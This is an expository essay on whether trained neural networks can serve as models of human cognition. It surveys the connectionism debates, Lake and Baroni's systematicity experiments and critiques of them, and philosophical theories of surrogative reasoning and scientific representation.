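# Trained neural networks as models of cognition: surrogative reasoning and controlled experiments

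## What it means to model thinking with a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, loosely based on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another along connections. Cognitive scientists have long used such networks as models of the human mind. They train a network on a task that people also learn, such as forming the past tense of verbs. Then they change its training or inner workings and draw conclusions about people from the results. Philosophers use the term "surrogative reasoning" for learning about one thing by studying another. Researchers have disputed since the 1980s whether trained networks are suitable for learning about people in this way.

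### How a network learns

Every unit has a numerical activation, and every connection has a numerical weight. What a unit does depends on its net input, which is the sum of its incoming activations, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. For example, if a unit has three inputs with activations 1, 0 and 1 and weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, its net input is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.9.

In the simplest networks, a unit switches on if its net input passes a threshold. Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 chapter *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, which started one of the field's major debates, used a probabilistic rule instead. Its units switch on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T)), where θ is the threshold and T sets how random the unit's response is. With θ at 0.4 and T at 1, the unit above switches on with probability 0.62.

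The network learns through many small adjustments to its weights and thresholds. Suppose the unit comes on when it should have stayed off. Their learning procedure then lowers the weight from every active input by a small fixed amount and raises the threshold by the same amount. If the step is 0.1, the weights of 0.5 and 0.4 drop to 0.4 and 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.5, and the same input now switches the unit on with probability 0.55. The middle weight doesn't change because its input was off.

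Most networks have their units arranged in layers: an input layer that takes in the data, an output layer that gives the response, and hidden layers between them. Hidden units pose a problem for error correction because the data contain no right answer for them. The usual solution, backpropagation, works out how much each weight contributed to the error at the output and adjusts that weight to reduce the error. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) lists what the researcher still has to choose: the architecture (which connections are possible), the training data, the learning rule and the objective (a mathematical measure of how far the network's outputs fall short of the target).

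Language models are usually trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "the dog chased the", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. The network isn't given grammatical information, such as what a noun is. According to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, large language models are trained on trillions of tokens, while a human learner encounters roughly 10 to 100 million words.

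### Models someone built and models someone trained

Psychologists already had quite different models of thinking, and still use them. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, call them cognitive process models. A researcher builds one by hand from parts such as sensory noise, a decision criterion or an error signal, each of which stands for a step or a quantity in the supposed mental process. The model typically has fewer than 20 adjustable parameters, which the researcher fits to the responses of individual participants. If evidence in the model accumulates until it reaches a threshold, the researcher knows what the threshold is for because they put it there.

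No one assigns roles to the weights of a trained network, which may number a thousand or a billion. Training usually adjusts them to do a task well rather than to reproduce human data, and hidden units acquire their roles in the process. This appeals to modellers because the network may find a solution no theorist had thought of, and if it makes the same errors as people, the modeller need not have built them in. But because the roles are not assigned, critics complain, as Ma and Peters report, that the modeller has replaced one black box with another.

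The standard vocabulary for specifying what a model is a model of comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of explanation. Adding up a shopping bill illustrates them. The computational level concerns the problem to be solved, which for everyone is to find the sum of the prices. The algorithmic level concerns the method. One shopper adds the columns and carries, another rounds every price up and subtracts the difference at the end, and the till works in binary. The implementation level concerns what physically does the work, whether neurons or silicon. Because two shoppers can use different methods and still agree on every total, a correct total is very little evidence of the method used, but a mistake such as a forgotten carry can reveal it.

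### Rules or connections

The debate in psychology over neural networks has mostly concerned the algorithmic level. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) traces the debate's background to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who proved in 1943 that networks of idealised neurons can compute any logical function. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron showed that a network with adjustable weights could learn to classify patterns. For decades, though, most cognitive scientists saw thinking as manipulating structured symbols according to rules, much as a computer runs a program. Interest in networks revived in the 1980s under the name connectionism, with hidden layers and backpropagation, and Rumelhart and McClelland chose to challenge the symbolic view where it looked strongest.

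Children learning English first use a few past tenses correctly, mostly irregular ones like *came* and *went*. Later they start saying *comed* and *goed*, and will give *ricked* as the past tense of an invented verb, *rick*. Later still, they return to the correct irregulars but keep adding *-ed* to new verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland's network went through a similar sequence without containing a rule, although the middle stage had looked like proof that children had found one. In the network, one pool of units coded the sound of a verb's root and another coded the sound of its past tense. Every unit in the first pool connected to every unit in the second, and all weights started at zero. As the network learned from pairs of roots and past tenses, it over-regularised irregular verbs and produced past tenses for verbs it had not been trained on. Rumelhart and McClelland compared the result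 to a honeycomb, in which balls of wax pressing on one another form a regular pattern that a rule can describe, although the rule is not stated anywhere in the wax.

Pinker and Prince criticized the model at length in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), though they admired how explicit it was. They argued that it could not represent certain words, could learn rules that no human language has, and performed poorly on the English past tense. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, cite their estimate that it chose the correct form for only about 67% of verbs. They also cite its error *ated* for *ate*, which children make only when they mistake *ate* for a present-tense stem. Pinker and Prince held that speakers form regular past tenses with a rule and store irregular ones in memory, which occasionally extends them by analogy. Corkery and colleagues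 (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, call this the dual-route view.

Pinker and Prince also distinguished two kinds of connectionism, and the distinction has outlasted the debate about verbs. In what they called implementational connectionism, networks are the machinery that runs mental rules, and the rules remain part of the explanation, just as a program still helps explain what a computer does after its chip has been described. In eliminative connectionism, the rules drop out of the explanation, except as a rough summary of what the network does. Rumelhart and McClelland's model was supposed to support the eliminative view.

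Thirty years later, Kirov and Cotterell tried a more modern network on the same problem and found that most of the old criticisms no longer applied. Much of what Pinker and Prince had shown was therefore about one network from 1986, and is weak evidence about what networks can do. But the newer results don't show that children learn the way the newer network does. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had "won", though they saw the 1986 model's core ideas being used in many areas of language research.

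A second criticism from 1988, by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, was harder to overcome. They called thought systematic because, for example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". The symbolic account explains this by saying that thought has parts that stand for John, Mary and loving, which the mind can combine in either order. A network of units and weights need not have such parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network without them fails to explain why thought is systematic, while a network with them is just a way of building a symbolic system. In the second case, they said, the network's inner states are "irrelevant for psychological theory" (quoted in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025).

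Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge was an argument about explanation, though people often take it for a prediction that networks will fail tests. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a toy language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could behave perfectly with only a list of the four. But if every mind that had any of these sentences had all of them, the list wouldn't explain why, while an analysis into two terms and a relation would.

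Connectionists have usually replied, as Millière recounts, that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, or that a network can have structured representations without implementing a symbolic system. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa instead challenged the symbolic theory. His argument, which *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) retells, is that a machine can compute over symbols for John, Mary and loving without being systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas partly concede this. One can write a symbolic grammar that allows "John loves Mary" and blocks "Mary loves John", they say, but only by adding a special clause, whereas systematicity requires no such addition. The symbolic theory therefore keeps an advantage, since it makes systematicity the default, but it does not guarantee systematicity as its proponents first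 claimed.

### The dilemma reopened

From the mid-2000s, researchers learned to train networks with many more layers, using far more data and computing power, and deep learning became the dominant approach in artificial intelligence. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, lets the item at one position in a sequence determine which other positions the network draws on. Even so, ordinary training on perfectly systematic data did not reliably produce systematic behaviour. Then Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, announced that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a standard transformer of about 1.4 million parameters.

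Their task uses a made-up language whose sentences translate into rows of coloured circles. *Dax* means red, *wif* green and *lug* blue. *Fep* repeats the colour before it three times, so *dax fep* is red red red. *Blicket* puts one colour on either side of another, so *wif blicket dax* is green red green, and *kiki* swaps what comes before it with what comes after. The learner sees 14 worked examples, then has to translate new strings such as *wif blicket dax kiki lug* (blue green red green).

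Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 small problems of this sort. Most had a new set of meanings, so memorising the vocabulary was useless and the network had to work out the meanings from the examples supplied with each problem. They call this meta-learning for compositionality. They froze the weights during testing. The 25 people in their experiment gave the correct translation 80.7% of the time. The network from the best of ten training runs scored 82.4% when its answers were drawn at random from its output probabilities, and 100% when it always gave its most likely answer.

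The network also made mistakes similar to people's, such as giving every word exactly one circle. This similarity is less informative than it would otherwise be, because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in the training answers at about the rate people make them. They also tested a symbolic model that contained the rules and had the same error tendencies. It predicted the human answers about as well as the network did (a log-likelihood of −357.2, against −358.1 for the network), so the answers on this task give little reason to prefer either account. The network did much better than the symbolic model on a more open-ended task, in which people guessed at meanings without any examples, but for that task it had been trained on other participants' guesses.

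Lake and Baroni acknowledged that, on two standard benchmarks, their method failed every item that required longer outputs or new kinds of sentence structure. They did not think children learn from thousands of artificial grammars, only that some similar kind of practice might matter in childhood.

Other researchers extended the training method to abstract spatial reasoning puzzles in *Compositional-ARC* (2025). Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, argued that networks now match people in compositionality when both are held to the same empirical standards, though they granted that small changes in input can still cause a language model to make mistakes. They concluded that symbols describe the problem minds solve, which is Marr's computational level, and that minds may solve it with something more like a network.

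Critics re-examined the network and its training data. Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 validation grammars used a combination of function rules that had already appeared in training, with only the words and colours changed. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network on 100 random strings in the grammar that people had learned, under every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the strings and always wrong on 25. Rules in training had produced between two and eight circles, and the network could not learn a rule that repeated a colour nine times or one that left it unchanged. When they retrained the network without rules of length four, it could not reliably handle that length, even though the training included lengths three and five.

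In the newest test, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, used two functions of familiar kinds, one that reverses the order of its material and one that preserves it, and kept everything within the trained lengths. They asked the network for a chain that reversed, preserved and reversed again. When they posed the inner part and the outer step as separate questions, the network got both right 98.8% of the time. It never got the whole chain right, and four times out of five its output was what three reversals would have produced. This result is harder to dismiss than those of the earlier tests, which a skeptic might say went beyond what the network had practised, a limit Lake and Baroni had acknowledged.

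Nobody has yet given those chains to people, as Willkomm and colleagues point out, so people may fail in the same place. If they do, the network would match human behaviour more closely than its critics allow, though people might still fail for a different reason. If people handle the chains easily, then this network, trained in this way, is a bad model of them, but the next one may do better, as happened with the past tense. Either way, drawing a conclusion about the mind from the network requires a justification that the experiment on the network does not supply.

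## Surrogative reasoning: learning about one thing by studying another

Philosophers of science have mostly looked for that kind of justification in cases simpler than a neural network, such as maps, scale models and early models of the atom. A shipbuilder, for example, tows a small wooden hull through a tank to find out how powerful an ocean liner's engine must be. Studying the hull only to learn about the liner is surrogative reasoning, a term the philosopher Chris Swoyer introduced in 1991. Philosophers call the object being studied, here the hull, the vehicle or simply the model. The target is what the researcher wants to learn about, here the liner.

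### Shared structure

Swoyer thought that surrogative reasoning works when the vehicle and the target share a structure. A structure here is a set of items plus the relations among them. It matters which items are related to which, but not what the items are or what the relations mean.

Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, illustrate this with a family and some books. The family consists of a grandfather, his daughter and her son, and the relation between them is "is a descendant of". The three books have, say, 100, 200 and 300 pages, and the relation between them is "has fewer pages than". If the son is matched with the shortest book, the daughter with the middle one and the grandfather with the longest, then one relative is a descendant of another exactly when the first one's book has fewer pages than the second one's.

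Mathematicians call such a matching an isomorphism. It is a function f that pairs the members of two sets one to one, with none left over, and preserves the relation. For any relatives x and y, x is a descendant of y if and only if f(x) has fewer pages than f(y). Someone who knows the matching can therefore work out the family tree from the bookshelf. To find out whether the son is a descendant of the grandfather, they check whether 100 is less than 300. Swoyer allowed looser mappings, but in his account too, a user can learn from the vehicle only about what the mapping preserves.

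Checking that the matching preserves the relation requires already knowing the family tree, so the books are useful only to someone who has another reason to trust the match. The same problem arises in every theory below.

### The logo, the map and the old map

Contessa (2007), in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, compares the London Underground's logo, its current map and a map from the 1930s, which all stand for the network. Anyone who can read the current map can use it to work out how to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. The logo doesn't allow this because it only denotes the network, as a name would.

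Contessa calls the map an epistemic representation of the network. By his definition, a vehicle is an epistemic representation of a target for a user if and only if that user can make valid surrogative inferences from the vehicle to the target. The user need not make any of these inferences, but there has to be a user, because a sheet of glossy paper with coloured lines on it represents nothing by itself.

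An inference is valid if it follows from the user's interpretation of the vehicle. On the standard interpretation of the Underground map, labelled circles and tabs stand for stations, and a coloured line between two of them stands for a direct train service. The map has a circle labelled Holborn but none labelled Louvre Rivoli, so a user can validly infer that London has a station called Holborn but none called Louvre Rivoli. A line joins Holborn to Bethnal Green but not to Highbury & Islington, so the user can also validly infer that direct trains run between Holborn and Bethnal Green but not between Holborn and Highbury & Islington. Contessa calls a valid inference sound when what the user concludes about the target is also true.

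The old map shows why the two need separate names. It has no line between Euston and Oxford Circus, so a user may validly infer that no direct train connects them. That conclusion is now false, because the Victoria line connects them. Validity in Contessa's sense guarantees only that the user has read the map correctly. In logic, a valid argument with true premises cannot have a false conclusion, so this inference would not count as valid, since its premise about the map is true.

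Faithfulness therefore comes in degrees. A representation is completely faithful if all the valid inferences from it are sound, partially faithful if some are, and completely unfaithful if none are. A completely faithful map need not be a replica. The Underground map omits the layout of the stations, but a user who reads it properly won't infer anything about it. A partially faithful map can still be useful to someone who knows its faults. A traveller who knows that the 1930s map is out of date can plan many journeys with it, as long as they don't take a missing line to mean that there is no train.

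Contessa applies the same distinctions to models of the atom. In J. J. Thomson's model, positive charge is spread evenly through the atom, so a thin gold foil should hardly deflect alpha particles. Even if all of the roughly 400 atoms in a particle's path pushed it the same way, it would turn only slightly. But in 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden found that about one particle in 20,000 was scattered at an average angle of 90 degrees. Ernest Rutherford's model, which packs the positive charge into a tiny nucleus, supports the correct conclusion that a few particles will be sharply deflected. Both models represent the atom, and both support valid inferences about the foil. Physicists needed an experiment on gold to learn which inference was sound, because they could not have learned this from further work on Thomson's model.

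### Resemblance

What makes such inferences possible in the first place? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), revised in May 2026, sets five conditions for an adequate theory:

- It must explain how reasoning about a model yields hypotheses about its target.
- It must allow for misrepresentation, so that Thomson's model counts as a wrong model of the atom rather than as no model of it.
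- It must make sense of models that have no target, such as models of the ether, which doesn't exist.
- It must give representation a direction, since a photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing but the wing doesn't represent the photograph.
- It must explain how the mathematics in a model applies to the physical world.

The oldest theory is that models represent things by resembling them, either in material features such as shape or in structure, as the books resemble the family. This makes surrogative reasoning easy to understand, because a feature that the two share can be found in one and inferred in the other. But the liner resembles the model hull as much as the hull resembles the liner, and only the hull represents the other. Resemblance can also be an accident. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has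 never seen Churchill and doesn't intend to draw him, so Putnam concluded that the trail does not represent him. Misrepresentation is an even bigger problem, because no model could be wrong if it had to share whatever features it represents its target as having.

Ronald Giere answered most of these objections by including the user in his account of representation. In his view, scientists represent a target by proposing that a model is similar to it in certain respects and for a certain purpose. Such a proposal has a direction and can be false. Resemblance still determines whether a representation is accurate, but it no longer makes an object a representation.

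Nguyen and Frigg doubt that resemblance can always do even this. The Underground map uses light blue for the Victoria line, but no feature of the line resembles light blue. A further difficulty for structural resemblance is that physical things don't have a single structure. The family of three has the same structure as the books if one asks who descends from whom, but a different structure if one asks who plays a musical instrument. Somebody has to choose a description of the target before a model can match its structure.

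### Suárez's two conditions

In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez (2004) gave up the search for a single relation that constitutes representation. He argued that scientists rely on similarity in some cases, isomorphism in others and sometimes stipulation, so representation can't consist in any of these. He proposed two necessary conditions instead. A represents B only if the "representational force" of A points towards B and A allows competent and informed people to draw specific inferences about B.

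Representational force is an object's capacity to lead an informed user to think of the target, and it depends on how people use the object. A spiral staircase can represent the mechanics of a spring to one group and the structure of DNA to another. The second condition rules out arbitrary signs. In Suárez's example, a sheet of paper stands for the sea and two pens stand for ships. One can move the pens around and infer that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. One could also stipulate that the pens stand for the sea and the paper for the ships, but then one could not infer anything about collisions.

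The theory allows for misrepresentation, because the conclusions don't have to be true. A photograph of Suárez waving a Union Jack at a royal parade might lead a competent viewer to infer that he is British. He isn't, but the viewer has drawn the inference correctly.

Contessa objects that Suárez's account leaves the user's ability to draw inferences as mysterious as fortune-telling. Suárez intended to leave it unexplained. He models his theory on deflationary theories of truth, which deny that there is any deep general account of what makes sentences true. On his view, some stronger relation will usually connect a model with its target, but the relation will differ from case to case. Nguyen and Frigg doubt the analogy, because truth is the counterpart of accurate representation, not of representation as such. They add that one can still reasonably ask what connects a particular model with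 its target. Suárez can accept that question, since he denies only that it has a general answer. But his two conditions are then of little help to a shipbuilder who has to defend a particular number. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord also put inference first, but they count only scientifically justified inferences.

### Interpretation

Contessa thinks the user's interpretation provides a general explanation. The user takes the vehicle as a whole to denote the target. They then pick out the relevant objects in each and pair them one to one, and do the same for the relevant properties, relations and mathematical functions. These pairings produce the rules for reading the Underground map. Contessa considers drawing inferences a symptom of representation, as certain spots are a symptom of measles rather than the disease itself.

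One objection is that this makes representation too easy. Someone could decide that the electron in Rutherford's model stands for a hockey puck and the nucleus for the frozen pond it slides on. It would then be valid to infer that the puck has a negative charge and travels round the ice in circles. Contessa accepts that Rutherford's model would then represent the puck, and says that anyone who finds this absurd is confusing representation with faithful representation. A scientist's serious hypothesis may also be wrong in every respect, and people would still regard it as a model of its target. Unlike the puck model, the hypothesis was worth investigating, but that is a difference in usefulness.

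The reply is convincing, but if Rutherford's model can represent a puck, then showing that a model represents something gives no reason to believe the conclusions drawn from it. Contessa accepts this and says that his theory needs a second theory alongside it to explain why what happens in a model should reveal anything true about the target.

The one-to-one pairing also fails for some useful models. Physicists use the Ising model to study phase transitions, and they learn a great deal about boiling from it. But as Nguyen and Frigg point out, the model has infinitely many sites and a pot of water has a finite number of molecules, so the two cannot be paired one-to-one. Contessa allows that there could be other kinds of interpretation, but he worked out only this one.

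### The model ship

Nguyen and Frigg designed their DEKI theory (denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation) for cases in which a model differs from its target and the user takes the difference into account. Their main example is a 1:100 model of the liner SS Monterey, whose owners want a new engine that will drive the ship at a certain speed.

Denotation is the simplest part. The model stands for the liner, and parts of the model stand for parts of the liner. For example, the model's tip stands for the liner's bow.

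Exemplification picks out the features that matter. An object exemplifies a feature when it has that feature and, in its setting, refers to it. A swatch of royal blue in a paint shop is also rectangular and printed on paper, but it exemplifies only its colour, because customers treat it as a sample of that alone. In the towing tank, the model ship exemplifies its resistance to being pulled through water, and its paint is irrelevant. Sometimes the model doesn't literally have the relevant feature. The economists Phillips and Newlyn built a hydraulic machine to model an economy. It contains water and no money, but its users interpret the flow of water as a flow of money, and under that interpretation the machine can exemplify economic features.

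Keying up converts the model's features into features that the target might have, and the key is the rule for doing this. For the ship, the key must take into account a finding by the nineteenth-century engineer William Froude. A ship and its model make the same pattern of waves only when the model's speed divided by the ship's equals the square root of the model's length divided by the ship's. At a scale of 1:100 this ratio is one tenth, so to learn about the liner at 20 knots, the shipbuilder tows the model at 2 knots. Towing the model at 20 knots and multiplying its resistance by 100 would give the wrong result.

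Suppose this takes a force of 1.7 newtons. Part of the force overcomes friction, which Froude calculated as f × S × V^1.825, where S is the area of hull under water, V is the speed and f depends on the hull's length and roughness. If friction accounts for 1.4 newtons, the other 0.3 goes into making waves. Froude found that this part increases in proportion to the amount of water the hull displaces, and a hull of the same shape that is 100 times as long displaces a million (100³) times as much. The liner's wave-making resistance is therefore 300,000 newtons. The shipbuilder then calculates the liner's friction from the formula and adds it.

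In the last step, imputation, the shipbuilder ascribes this resistance to the liner. If the ascription is false, the model misrepresents the liner. If the liner is never built, the model has no target, but it is still a ship model because its users interpret it as one. DEKI thus meets most of the encyclopedia's conditions. Frigg and Nguyen, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, acknowledge there that the applicability of mathematics is an exception.

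Nguyen and Frigg distinguish DEKI from the resemblance theory because only some keys rely on resemblance. Litmus paper turns red in acid, for example, but redness does not resemble acidity. The model hull does resemble the liner, since it has the same shape and the speeds differ so that the waves will match. But Nguyen and Frigg say that listing these resemblances afterwards would not explain how the shipbuilder got from 0.3 newtons to 300,000.

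Millson and Risjord raise a harder objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that DEKI cannot distinguish justified inferences from unjustified ones. The ship example supports them. A shipbuilder who simply multiplied 0.3 by 100 would conclude that an ocean liner's wave-making resistance is 30 newtons, about the weight of three litres of water, and would still have met all four of DEKI's conditions. Nguyen and Frigg hold that scientists in each field must find the right key, and that whether an ascription is true has to be settled elsewhere. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that DEKI shows where a justification is needed without supplying one. Froude supplied one for ships by dragging planks through a tank in Torquay and systematically comparing ships with their models.

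### A salt shaker for Madagascar

Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2006 that scientific representation needs no special theory. They said that the philosophy of mind has to explain how thoughts represent things, and that anything else can then represent whatever someone stipulates. A salt shaker, for example, can represent Madagascar if someone says it does.

It is hard to see how anyone could learn about Madagascar from the salt shaker. Callender and Cohen grant that some representations are more useful than others, but they regard usefulness as a practical matter, separate from whether something is a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that even if this is right, somebody still has to explain how people learn from models.

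The rival theories treat the shaker differently. If any resemblance were enough, the shaker would represent Madagascar without the diner's help, because any two objects are alike in some way. Giere's version avoids this, since the diner hasn't proposed any similarity. For Suárez, stipulation gives the shaker representational force, but the shaker fails his second condition because it supports no specific inferences. For Contessa, it is like the Underground logo, which only denotes something. In Nguyen and Frigg's terms, it has denotation but lacks the other three parts of DEKI.

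The encyclopedia also considers a case where the diner adds a pepper mill to stand for Mozambique, puts it to the left of the shaker, and stipulates that "to the right of" means "to the east of". A guest can now correctly infer that Madagascar is east of Mozambique. The encyclopedia argues that this takes more than the original stipulation. Callender and Cohen could answer that the additions are stipulations too, which seems fair as far as validity goes. But stipulation cannot make the inference sound. If the diner had put the mill on the other side, the guest could have inferred just as validly that Madagascar is west of Mozambique, so the guest learns some geography only because the diner already knew it.

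The shipbuilder is better off than the guest because nobody chose the model hull's resistance. The shipbuilder had to tow the hull to measure the 1.7 newtons, so the result could surprise the person who made the model. The shipbuilder can learn about the liner from this measurement only by using Froude's key.

### Models as artefacts

All these theories treat a model as a stand-in for a particular target. The philosopher Tarja Knuuttila thinks this is too narrow. She regards models as artefacts that people make from particular materials and media, and learn from by building and handling. In *Surrogate Reasoning*, a lecture with examples from economics and synthetic biology, Knuuttila (2023) argues that philosophers have conflated surrogate reasoning with representation. She would extend the discussion to many kinds of constructed object, the analogies and other relations among them, and their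 relations with features of the natural and social world.

Her approach suits models that have no target. Biologists have studied model populations with four sexes to see how they would develop, although no such population exists. Such a model cannot be faithful or unfaithful to anything, but its builder can still find out what follows from its assumptions. People can also learn from Phillips and Newlyn's machine by operating it. They interpret a valve's setting as the tax rate, so they can turn the valve, see where the water goes and learn how the machine's parts affect one another before deciding whether it represents any real economy.

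According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sartori (2026) finds the artefactual view inadequate and offers an account that keeps representation central while adopting some of that view's insights. Nguyen and Frigg also allow that people can build and study a model that has no target, so the two sides disagree more about what to call the activity than about what it can establish. Turning the valve shows how water moves through the machine, but using the result to set a real tax rate also requires evidence that money moves through the economy in a corresponding way.

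## Whether a trained network can stand for a mind

The tax valve on Phillips and Newlyn's machine has a meaning because the machine's users gave it one, but nobody gives a meaning to the individual weights of a trained network. Some philosophers of science conclude that a network can't represent anything in the way that a map or a model ship does. If they are right, surrogative reasoning from networks to minds fails regardless of the results of any experiment.

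### The sceptical argument

The argument comes mainly from the philosopher Florian Boge. It has two premises:

- To reason from a model to its target, people must interpret parts of the model as features of the target.
- The weights and units of a trained network have no such interpretation.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, concludes that a trained network is not a scientific representation of its target, and contrasts networks with a physicist's model of a block bobbing on a spring. One term in the model's equation stands for the block's position and another for the friction that slows it. A physicist can increase the friction term and infer how the block would move in thick oil. Researchers don't use a network's weights this way.

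A very small network shows why. Many staircase lights have one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and are on when exactly one switch is up. Let a and b represent the two switches, each 1 when up and 0 when down. A network with two hidden units can predict the light. The first unit's activation is a + b. The second's is a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the first activation minus twice the second. With one switch up, the output is 1 − 0 = 1, so the light is on. With both up it is 2 − 2 = 0, and with neither up it is also 0.

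A second network also always gets the light right. Its hidden units have activations a − b and b − a, with negative values again replaced by zero, and its output is their sum. Its inputs and outputs mean the same thing as the first network's. But an electrician could learn nothing about the staircase's wiring by taking either network apart. For example, nothing in the wiring corresponds to the "twice" in the first network, and the second network works without it.

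Boge allows that a network's complete mapping from inputs to outputs may represent something about the system that produced the data, but only in a limited sense. Boge also distinguishes being a representation from having representations, as an animal might have an inner representation of a predator. A network could have inner states that stand for things in its input and still not be a model of anything. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also thinks people conflate two notions of representation, but concludes that networks do represent their targets, as highly idealised models.

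### Why the parts are hard to interpret

Kieval points out in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a network is, in one sense, completely transparent. Anyone who has the weights can inspect them all and repeat every calculation. The obstacle is time, since even networks now considered very small typically have tens of millions of adjustable numbers. Reading out ten million of them at one a second would take nearly four months.

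A network is hard to understand mainly because its weights rarely have fixed effects that someone could name, and less because of its size. The effect of one input depends on the other inputs, through layer after layer. A statistical model of house prices, by contrast, might add a fixed sum for every bedroom and subtract a fixed sum for every kilometre from the station. With ten thousand such terms, nobody could keep the model in mind, but each number would still describe a fixed effect on the price.

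The units are often no easier to interpret. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. If a unit activates for pictures of both dogs and teapots, a researcher who tested it only on dogs might label it the dog unit and wrongly predict that it won't respond to teapots.

Boge raises the further worry that a network may succeed because it has found real features of the data for which no human has a concept. In psychology, such a network might predict very accurately which gambles people accept without giving psychologists a better idea of why they accept them.

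### Coins on a checkerboard

The philosopher Emily Sullivan has two replies to this kind of scepticism. One, which Kieval recounts, is that networks work like highly idealised toy models. Scientists learn from toy models that hardly resemble their targets, so a lack of resemblance doesn't disqualify a network.

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* describes the standard example, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest free square. By the time no more moves are needed, the coins are always segregated. In real cities, moving costs money and landlords may discriminate, so people who use the model infer only that mild preferences can make a city prone to segregation.

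Sullivan thinks that users can interpret networks in a similar way. One network that detects skin cancer receives photographs shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. These look quite unlike a patient's skin, but someone who knows about the shrinking can still draw conclusions about the patient's mole. Users also don't have to assign a meaning to every weight. Researchers can estimate which features of a picture influenced the network's answer and then interpret those features as possible signs of cancer.

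Kieval agrees that interpretation matters more than resemblance but rejects the comparison with Schelling's model. In that model, the coins stand for households, the squares for houses and the moving rule for a preference, and people reason with these parts. People who use a network mostly read off its answer. They can investigate it afterwards with methods such as activation patching, which changes a network's internal activity to see how the output changes. Kieval objects that these methods mainly explain the network and do not necessarily provide a usable representation of the target.

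Schelling's model is a poor example for Sullivan's purpose. It has few parts and its users have interpreted all the important ones, so it fits the sceptic's first premise very well. But Sullivan is right that the interpreted parts don't have to be the smallest ones, since users can interpret the coins without interpreting the metal they are made of.

### Opacity or missing evidence

Sullivan's other reply is that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target. When Schelling introduced the checkerboard model, nobody had shown that the preferences it assumes affect where people actually live, so it explained only how segregation could come about. Years later, empirical studies provided some limited evidence that they do. This made the model more informative about real cities, although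 nobody had learned anything new about how the model itself worked.

Scientists also use many components without knowing how they work. A climate model may need the factorial of 7, which is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. A computer can calculate this by at least two different procedures, and the climate scientist doesn't need to know which one it used.

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. The skin cancer network has a strong link to its target, since doctors already know a lot about how the look of a mole relates to cancer. The link is weaker for Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records. It did worse than expected on one common form of diabetes, and its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the network was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests rather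 than on signs of disease.

The link between network and mind is weakest for a network that predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, it identified the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence both faces and orientation. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which such hormones don't explain.

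These cases give good reason to think that the link matters. They don't show that opacity is harmless, because all three networks were opaque. The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart made this point against Sullivan. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes their more demanding view that understanding a target through a network also takes some understanding of the network.

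Räz and Beisbart deny that a network is like a program that computes factorials. The factorial has an exact definition that anyone can use to check the program's answer, but there is no comparable definition of, say, a handwritten 7. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. Researchers test a digit-reading network on perhaps 10,000 of them and have to hope that it handles the others in the same way.

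A trained network may fail to stand for a mind. Sullivan herself mentions an image classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. She thinks that maps of the most influential parts of an image give researchers enough insight to catch such mistakes. Räz and Beisbart reply that each map covers only one image and may be of little help in understanding how the network handles the next. Both sides therefore accept that researchers must know something about the network, but they disagree about how much. Räz and Beisbart also grant that an opaque network can help researchers form hypotheses, and that Sullivan's claim is plausible for weaker kinds of understanding than explanation. In *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), Beisbart returns to the question of when networks provide explanatory understanding.

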